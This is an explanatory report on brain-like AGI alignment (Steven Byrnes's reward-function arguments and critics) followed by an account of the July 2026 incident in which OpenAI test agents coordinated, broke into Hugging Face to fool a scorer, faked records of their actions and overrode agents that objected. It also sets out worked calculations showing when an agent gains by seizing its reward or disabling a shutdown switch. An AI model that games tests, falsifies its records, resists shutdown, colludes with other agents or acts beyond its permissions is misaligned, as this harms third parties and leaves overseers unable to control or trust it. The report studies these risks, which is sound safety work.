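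The case against partial copies now depends more on which parts their makers copy than on how well they understand them. The fly model has a fly's feeding reflex but no hunger, because hunger works largely through chemical signals that the model leaves out. A human copy with similar omissions might lack compassion or fear of punishment, but it might also lack ambition and the wish to survive, and so have little reason to resist being switched off. It is hard to say whether a partial copy would be more dangerous than the original without knowing which drives its makers had included. Some researchers hope to include human-like social drives as a safeguard.

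## Brain-like AGI, a design that does not yet exist

Brain-like AGI is Steven Byrnes's term for a hypothetical general intelligence that uses the main learning algorithms of the human brain, on any hardware. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, thinks its builders will probably give it motives that lead it to escape their control, and that human extinction is a likely result. He makes this argument in a series of 15 posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

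Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the case for worry depends on reasoning about how one would learn. In *"Intro to brain-like-AGI safety" series just finished*, Byrnes likens the knowledge its builders would need to that of engineers who can train an image-recognition network without understanding what it has learned. The builders would not need a wiring diagram like the fly's, and the result would be a partial copy of the kind Bostrom warned about.

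### One part learns and the other steers

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), the third post in the series, divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that doesn't. The first, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex. Its signals are useless at birth, but it learns from experience to model the world and make plans. The other, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which control reflexes and send reward signals to the Learning Subsystem.

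These rewards make eating pleasant when an animal is hungry and make injury unpleasant. Byrnes calls their sources innate drives, and he thinks they explain why similar learning algorithms produce such different animals. As a simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a human brainstem rewards high social status. In a brain-like AGI, the equivalent would be a reward function in the source code, and programmers could put whatever they liked in it.

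Byrnes expects builders to copy the brain's learning part, add the few drives it needs in order to learn, such as curiosity, and invent the rest. They could easily write a reward for increasing a company's bank balance, but not one for sympathy, because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain produces it. They would also have little reason to wait, since a machine can apparently be intelligent without sympathy. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science and carry out elaborate plans although they seem to lack some of the usual social instincts.

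Sociopaths show that intelligence doesn't require a conscience, but not that it can develop without any interest in people. Byrnes acknowledges that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. He thinks builders may have to add a drive to pay attention to human speech and activities.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes lists supporters and opponents of his view in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). The supporters include Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account a "remarkable synthesis". Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists would probably reject Byrnes's view, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. If they are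 right, copying the brain's learning algorithms would not be enough to make a brain-like AGI. It would then be harder to build, but its builders would still have to choose its rewards.

### How rewards become goals

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to use something close to actor-critic reinforcement learning with a model of the world. The actor proposes plans, the model predicts their consequences, and the critic estimates how much reward they will bring. The critic learns from its mistakes, which a standard rule measures as follows:

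δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate of all future reward from the present situation s. After one step, the machine receives a reward r and is in a new situation, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The critic raises its estimate if δ is positive, which means the result was better than estimated, and lowers it if δ is negative.

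Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 at every step for serving people, γ is 0.9, and the critic's estimate starts at zero. The first error is then 1. If the critic corrects half of each error, its estimate rises to 0.5. The next error is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.95, and the estimate rises to 0.975. It keeps rising towards 10, where the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The rewards total 10 because each counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, giving 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on.

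Suppose the machine could seize its reward signal by hacking the computer that calculates it. It would receive a reward of −5 for the current step and 10 for every step after that. An endless reward of 10 a step is worth 100 when it begins, and 90 one step before, when the machine hacks the computer. The plan is therefore worth −5 + 90 = 85, compared with 10 for continuing to serve people.

A machine that learned only by trial and error might never discover this. If it seized the signal once, its critic would have no experience of the new situation and might value it at zero. The error would then be −5 + 0 − 10 = −15, so the attempt would look like a bad mistake. The critic would calculate an error of −5 + 90 − 10 = +75 for the same step only after the machine had stayed long enough to learn that the new situation is worth 100. A machine with a good model of the world could work this out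 without trying it.

Even such a machine might not want the reward signal for its own sake. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) points out that the same history of rewards fits many different goals. A machine that loses points when its operators catch it lying might learn to dislike lying, or only to dislike getting caught. Similarly, the machine in the example might have learned to value either serving people or the reward itself, and its behaviour so far would look the same.

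A critic that predicts reward perfectly will rate seizing control of the reward signal very highly. If its predictions are imperfect, the machine is pursuing something other than the reward its builders specified, and they may not know what. Byrnes concludes that engineers should sometimes want the critic to be wrong. They would need to prevent it from learning that seizing the signal produces high reward.

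### Badly specified rewards

A machine can also go wrong without tampering with its reward signal, if the reward measures something slightly different from what its makers want. Byrnes retells a story about a Soviet shoe factory that earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made tiny children's shoes. Similarly, one program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. In a boat-racing game, an agent collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the course.

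Byrnes argues that loopholes are hard to exclude because programmers want machines to find solutions that nobody has thought of. The reward function does not separate a brilliant solution from a cheat, because both score well. A machine with a drive to increase a bank balance might start by giving good investment advice. Once it became more capable, it might borrow money in its owner's name or hack into the bank.

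Byrnes doubts that making a machine more intelligent would solve this problem. He thinks it would understand what its makers meant but probably wouldn't care. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they meant people to eat their children. People would understand the aliens' intention and fight them anyway.

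Programmers could instead reward the machine for doing what people mean, but they would still have to turn that into code. For example, they could reward it by pressing a button whenever they approved of its behaviour, but a sufficiently powerful machine might then torture them until they pressed the button.

### Why many goals lead to the same dangerous steps

A harmless-sounding goal can have dangerous consequences. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that wants to cure cancer. Like the machine that fetches coffee, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It could also improve its chances of success by gaining money, influence and knowledge, building more machines with the same goal, and preventing people from changing its goal. If it saw its programmer open a laptop to reprogram it, it might realize that this would make a cure less likely, and look for a way to deceive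 her. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

The machine in the numerical example has a similar incentive even if it can't seize its reward. As long as it keeps serving people, its future is worth 10. If someone is going to switch it off after this step, its future is worth only 1. It would therefore gain by disabling the switch if doing so reduced its reward by less than 9. It would have this incentive even if it didn't fear death. Byrnes compares such a machine to a sick and exhausted novelist who refuses to die before finishing a book.

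Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people for higher reward and acquire goals that conflict with human interests. The problem therefore doesn't depend on copying the brain, though Byrnes thinks it would be more severe in brain-like AGI.

Some goals give a machine less reason to seek power. Instrumental convergence comes mainly from preferences about the future, especially weeks or more ahead, because the benefits of gaining resources take time to arrive. In the numerical example, seizing the reward signal is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.3, serving people is worth about 1.4 and seizing the signal about −0.7. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) also describes a desire for the world to keep a certain property continuously. That desire isn't only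 about the distant future, so it doesn't lead to the full set of dangerous steps.

Byrnes doesn't think builders can solve the problem by removing long-term preferences altogether. They might try and fail. If they succeeded, their machine would achieve little, and a less cautious competitor would build one that achieved more. But he also doesn't think a powerful machine must have preferences only about future outcomes. People care about outcomes and also about things like being honest, and together they have still developed science and a global economy. He thinks a brain-like AGI could perhaps have a similar mixture, though nobody yet knows how to produce it.

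### When engineers can no longer switch it off and try again

When an AI agent behaves badly today, engineers switch it off, change its reward or training, and start again. This works well for an agent steering a boat in a video game. Byrnes expects it to keep working until a machine can foresee this response and plan around it. Such a machine might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere.

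The machine might wait to seize the reward until it is likely enough to succeed. Suppose the operators would switch it off for good after a failed attempt. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth −5 + 90p. This exceeds 10, the value of serving people, only when p is above one in six. With a one-in-ten chance, the attempt is worth 4, so the machine keeps serving people. With an even chance, it is worth 40. Below the threshold, the machine behaves just like one that wants to serve people, so its operators can learn little from its good record about what it would do with better odds. Byrnes compares this to human coups, which people rarely attempt until they expect to succeed.

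This part of the argument assumes a lot about the machine, which must have goals that extend into the future, understand its own situation, and plan well enough to deceive people and act outside the tasks they give it. It must also judge its chances of success accurately. A machine that overestimated them would try too early and probably get caught, which would warn people before a more capable machine succeeded. Security also matters in this example because the machine keeps working as long as its chance of success stays below one in six.

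Byrnes says little in these posts about how often machines would misjudge their chances. He expects impressive demonstrations and growing profits until the danger appears. But developers build many versions of a system, with different goals and levels of skill, and it would be surprising if every one of them waited for the right moment. Any that acted too early would give people a warning, though people might not act on it.

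Engineers might also try to read the machine's plans. Byrnes supports research on this but doubts it would be enough. The machine's model of the world would have millions of unlabelled entries, some as hard to describe as the habits of a charismatic salesperson. The model would also keep changing as the machine learned, so engineers would have to pause the machine repeatedly to recheck the model, while less careful companies let their machines run.

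Continual learning could also change a brain-like AGI's goals. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been helpful for seven years and then reads a philosophy book that convinces it everything has a mind. When it applies its old values to this new belief, it no longer values human lives over rocks. The example is deliberately absurd, but people do change their goals after a religious conversion or a loss of faith, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

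Ideally, a brain-like AGI would want people to be able to correct it and switch it off, a property researchers call corrigibility. Byrnes points out that it can't have this motive from the beginning, because its learned preferences start out random. Early in training, it would be safe because it was too incompetent to interfere. To keep it safe, its builders would have to make it want to cooperate before it became able to interfere. Byrnes describes this transition as terrifying.

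### Hawkins's objection

Jeff Hawkins, who studies the neocortex and wants to build AI on its principles, has a two-part theory of the brain much like Byrnes's but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins writes that the neocortex, a thin sheet of tissue that makes up most of the human cortex, learns a model of the world that by itself has no goals or values. Greed, hunger and the fear of death come from older parts of the brain, which he doesn't plan to copy. He accepts that AI carries some risk, but according to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, he told the writer Sam Harris that the risk isn't existential.

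Byrnes agrees that a neocortex alone would be safe, like a map lying on a table, but replies that nobody intends to build only that. MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would make random moves if its reward function always returned zero. Similarly, a copied neocortex would need a source of motivation to do anything useful. Byrnes complains that Hawkins pays little attention to how that part would work.

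Hawkins says that machines won't have human-like drives unless people deliberately add them. *A new theory of intelligence*, a review of his book, finds this "not wholly reassuring". It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a machine with any goal would develop subordinate goals, including staying in existence. Hawkins is probably right that a machine without a brainstem would not dread death, but one built to cure cancer would still have a reason to keep itself running.

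Hawkins's best defence would be to use a copied neocortex only as a map, without letting it act. People could ask it what would happen if they tried a certain drug, then decide for themselves what to do. This would be much safer than a machine that acted on its own predictions, although people might come to follow the map's answers without checking them. But Byrnes thinks a machine needs at least curiosity to learn a good map. Developers would also face strong commercial pressure to connect the map to something that could act.

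Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, goes further than Byrnes and argues that any general intelligence needs a drive for self-preservation, along with curiosity and the motivation to learn. Even a robot waiter would need enough independence to deal with unexpected situations, and the same independence would let it disobey. Minai therefore thinks people should expect only what he calls bounded alignment, behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, which is roughly what they expect from a well-trained dog.

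That standard seems reasonable for a waiter but is less comforting for a machine that thinks faster than people and can copy itself, because one serious lapse could be irreversible. Minai's claim about self-preservation also seems too strong. Soldiers and parents sometimes give up their lives for others without being any less intelligent, so a general intelligence can at least rank other goals above survival.

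### Building in human social drives

If a brain-like AGI must have drives, its builders could try to give it good ones. David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly proposed this in a 2017 paper on brain-inspired AGI. They suggested that drives promoting social interaction might be essential for developing human-like thinking, and could also be a starting point for making machines friendly to people. That would be lucky, because a company that left out the social drives to save time would also end up with a less capable machine.

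Herd has since written that he no longer considers this approach adequate, even for a fairly human-like AGI. He now thinks that such a machine probably won't have human social instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. He adds that even people with those instincts behave well only within a particular social setting, which an AGI would not share. He points to genocide and slavery, which psychopaths helped start but in which people with normal social instincts also took part, sometimes because they had convinced themselves that the victims deserved it or because refusing would have endangered their own families.

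Byrnes still thinks social drives are worth pursuing, though he is not optimistic. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he assumes that someone has already built a powerful brain-like AGI with no concern for human welfare, and that other groups will do the same within a year or two at most. In his scenario, the builders ask him what reward function to use. He says this situation would probably end in human extinction, but he wants to find the plan with the best chance of avoiding that.

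Byrnes's plan relies on two drives he believes people have. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend is happy and bad when the friend suffers. Approval Reward makes a person feel good when people they admire think well of them. It also leads people to take pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching. He would leave out two related drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights.

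Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. A machine that wanted only to maximise human pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. It would also need something like Approval Reward, so that it respected people's own wishes and took pride in following social norms. He isn't sure that even this combination would work.

One of his worries is whom the machine would sympathise with. People seem to have innate ways of recognising other people by their faces, voices and movements, but these give uncertain results in borderline cases. For example, some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't. An AGI might care about humans as little as people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

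Another worry is that human honesty may depend partly on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A far more intelligent machine could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so if its honesty depended on such shame, nothing would stop it from lying. If it still wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it.

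Byrnes also argues the other side. People can feel pride or shame when they imagine how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't catch them, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into admiring them. This kind of pride might survive a huge difference in power. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, particularly because Lee still depended on other people's cooperation, which a powerful AGI might not need.

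In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes argues that raising the machine in a loving family would not be enough on its own. A good upbringing works on children because they already have drives that respond to affection and approval. A machine without those drives could live in the same home and learn only to predict what its parents will do.

### Critics of the ruthless agent

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI safety research as a whole has relied too much on comparisons with animals. He writes that researchers have mistaken "possibilities" for "inevitabilities" by assuming that any sufficiently capable system will resemble a creature that has a single point of view and acts in the world. AI systems, unlike animals, did not evolve through a struggle to survive and reproduce. Drexler considers even the standard model of a rational agent anthropomorphic, because people invented it as an idealised description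 of themselves.

This is a good objection to the claim that all powerful AI must be dangerous in the way Byrnes describes. It is weaker against his argument about brain-like AGI, a machine that people would deliberately build to learn and plan as animals do. Drexler accepts that AI systems could be like this, though they don't have to be. The disagreement is therefore partly about what people will choose to build. If collections of narrow tools can do the same work as an independent agent, companies will have less reason to build the agent.

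Other critics could accept that a brain-like AGI would be an agent but doubt that it would be ruthless. Parents never pass on their values perfectly, yet most children grow up to be tolerable adults. If builders could align machines about as well as parents align children, that might be enough. Byrnes would answer that children start with human drives, while the machine would start with whatever its programmers wrote. His argument therefore depends most on his prediction that they will write something dangerous, which could be wrong. A company whose early prototypes cheated and lied would have commercial as well as moral reasons to look for a better reward function.

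In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that aligning brain-like AGI is much harder than most researchers who work on language models believe, but not quite as hard as Yudkowsky believes.

### Why ordinary chips would be enough

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to run on silicon chips, and he thinks programmers could simulate any biological features that turned out to matter, including hormones and a body. His argument does not require spikes, nanowires or living cells, so the danger would lie in the algorithm and its rewards. He guesses that once the algorithm exists, the world will already have enough chips and electricity to run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of brain-like AGIs.

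His estimate is plausible but impossible to check, because nobody knows the algorithm. Simulating every neuron can be slow, as it was with the fruit fly model, but a brain-like AGI would need to reproduce only what the neurons compute. If training it also needed little computing power, as Byrnes assumes in his 2026 notes, laws based on the number of training operations might not cover it. Governments would also struggle to track the training, because a small group could do it with hardware that many companies own.

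Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could take more or less time and ends his forecast with "Shrug". The forecast is mainly useful as a reason to start work on the reward problem now, since he considers it unsolved.

### Whether language models will get there first

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models are AGI. He argues that most of their abilities come from imitating human writing. This helps them follow instructions sensibly, but he thinks it also prevents them from working out much that people haven't already worked out. As a test, he suggests founding a company and building it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He wrote in early 2026 that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this.

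Their success since then with research-level mathematics and long programming jobs has weakened his case, because a proof that nobody had found before is hard to explain as mere imitation. But a computer can often check a proof or run a program within minutes, so a model can practise these tasks with quick, clear feedback. A company's founder may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, so success at mathematics is limited evidence that a model could do that kind of work.

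Byrnes says he means the ability to learn an unfamiliar system or subject on the fly. He admits that no single task can test this, because a model might already know how to do any task researchers choose. That is a fair point, but it also makes his doubt hard to refute. The company test is more useful because people could at least agree on whether a model had passed it.

If Byrnes is wrong about language models, his worry about rewards could still apply to them. Developers increasingly train these models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and he writes that many of the reasons for optimism about current models have come to apply less over time. The agents that exceeded their limits at OpenAI in July 2026 were language models, whose design was not copied from the neocortex.

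## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models on conventional chips, with no spiking neurons, nanowires or living cells. This report includes them because theirs is the best-documented case of trained neural networks acting outside the limits people had set. A brain-based machine that learned from rewards could go wrong in a similar way, and investigators might have much less evidence to examine.

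Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report. OpenAI also asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so they did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

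### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

To decide what safeguards its models would need, OpenAI tested how well they could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret answer called a flag. The instructions told the agents to use only that flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before July.

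OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI ran both models with fewer safeguards than it gives its released products.

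### From a message board to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon divided up the work. One with an unusually large budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that received them passed parts on to others. The agents also got in each other's way. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. OpenAI writes that the "swarm", as some of the agents called it, was not a perfectly coherent intelligence.

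On 10 July an agent obtained working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them on the board. Early the next day, agents began extracting data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack by then.

Most of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and it's unclear why. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped at once and the investigators saw no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out together. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had not recognised its part in the intrusion by then.

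Other agents meanwhile attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to this activity, and they began to stop the tests. The next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

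The damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July and concluded that the agents had spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They could have done far more harm with that access, but they mostly ignored anything unrelated to their test.

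### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag as well as the flag itself. Hugging Face's investigators thought at first that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but many of the agents already had a way to work out their flags within hours of finding the message board.

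The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and the two motives were often hard to separate.

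The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained a flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part. In July, Fortune (2026) had written that the agents may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The August reports support Carreira's point but not the idea that the agents didn't know they were doing anything wrong.

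Some agents refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. But objections could be easily overcome. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then treated this message as permission, although no person had given any.

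Some agents also ran risky experiments to help the group, even though doing so was likely to end their own run or make them fail their task. This doesn't fit the usual picture of a machine that protects itself to reach its goal. Most of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on some tasks. Still, their behavior means a group of agents can be hard to control even if none of them tries to stay switched on.

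### Warning signs and rewards for cheating

OpenAI had more than two months' warning. Agents first left each other messages during training on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a software service and caused an outage, but the people who handled it did not know how significant the earlier behaviours were. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and restarted its tests. The agents had a new board within about a day.

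Erasing the board had removed the models' means of communication, but they still tended to look for one. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company later called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, adding the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, without changing the models' weights. The evidence for this reduction is OpenAI's own test, which it designed after the incident.

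Training probably made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication also became more common. OpenAI compares the cheating to the boat-racing agent that drove in circles to collect points.

Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose a solved task scores 1 and everything else scores 0. An honest attempt at an impossible task always scores 0, while a cheat that works once in 50 tries scores 0.02 on average. Training will therefore favour the cheat, even though it nearly always fails.

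If a machine can score 0.3 by stopping and correctly reporting that the task is broken, cheating earns a higher average score only if it works more than 30% of the time. If each failed cheat also loses a point, the average score for cheating is p − (1 − p), where p is the chance that the cheat works, and this exceeds 0.3 only when p is above 0.65. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The scoring has to distinguish broken tasks from difficult ones, or a machine could score 0.3 by giving up whenever its chance of success was below 30%.

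### Other incidents in 2026

Other companies have had this problem too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found that its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face remains the most severe case it has identified, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

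### Loss of control or a badly run test

Many people close to the incident treat it as early evidence of active loss of control, in which a system works against human control. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". On this view, the agents showed several abilities that would make a more capable system dangerous. They coordinated in secret, acquired access nobody had given them, and kept going when they knew they were out of bounds.

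The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed interest in this, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that an agent had successfully faked. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests. In every case they examined, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person, but the same method could also mislead human investigators.

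Others see a badly run test. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blamed a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety and set aside the "science fiction" picture of AI out of control, according to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails on the company's released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had given persistent agents impossible tasks, removed safeguards and left its monitors off. People regained control within days.

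The incident does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Although OpenAI delayed its research and moved staff to security, Hugging Face could end the intrusion by locking the agents out. The research model's commands reached other companies, but the model itself kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping its own tests. That would not have worked if the model had copied itself elsewhere.

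The bad test gave the agents the opportunity and a reason to cheat, but it did not make them join an attack that they recognised as unethical. The recovery was also partly luck, since most of the attackers stopped before Hugging Face shut anyone out, apparently for reasons unrelated to the attack. The failure by OpenAI's staff looks more like passive loss of control. They had monitors and off switches throughout, but for more than two months they didn't use them in time.

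### Lawsuits and pauses

On 3 August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California sued on 16 November, in the first state lawsuit over the attacks (Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and wants a court to order safer testing and financial penalties.

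According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It paused again after a research model gained limited internet access during training on 20 September. California alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but did not stop the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until people stopped it.

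The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape its test environments. The agents found ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed. OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a separate review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

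### The dispute over a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in a September essay. In a second essay on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that it would give the company time to strengthen its safeguards. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

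Amodei also wants a federal law, because voluntary steps cannot bind every company. The law would require companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and would let a regulator block the release of a model that is too dangerous. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The essay also proposes a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

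Some critics think this is too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

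Others think a slowdown is unnecessary or distrust the motives of those calling for it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need one, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that critics in China called the proposal a Cold War tactic. Altman has complained that people accuse his company of trying to capture regulators when it talks about caution, and ask it not to kill everyone when it talks only about speed.

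The most common practical objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. The article concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the objection, though the estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following others, which is hard to measure from outside.

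Altman still defends gradual release as the only known way to make AI safe, because some risks appear only in real use. In November he said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work after the incident, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Gradual release is a reasonable policy for products, but it would not have prevented this attack, which came mainly from a model OpenAI never meant to release.

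Development has continued. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. Leading AI companies have also signed a White House agreement on responsible development, but it is not binding.

### What would carry over to neuromorphic machines

Training by reward would work almost the same way on brain-based machines, because the incentive to cheat on impossible tasks doesn't depend on the hardware. A delivery drone that lost points for every undelivered parcel would have a similar incentive if someone gave it an address that didn't exist. Its engineers would need to give it an acceptable way to fail, such as returning to base without losing points.

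The rest of the incident would be harder for a neuromorphic system to repeat. The agents could write software, read research papers and send messages, whereas the Delft drone's network can only send four numbers to an autopilot. A language model converted to a spiking network could do more, but existing ones are much less capable than the models OpenAI was testing.

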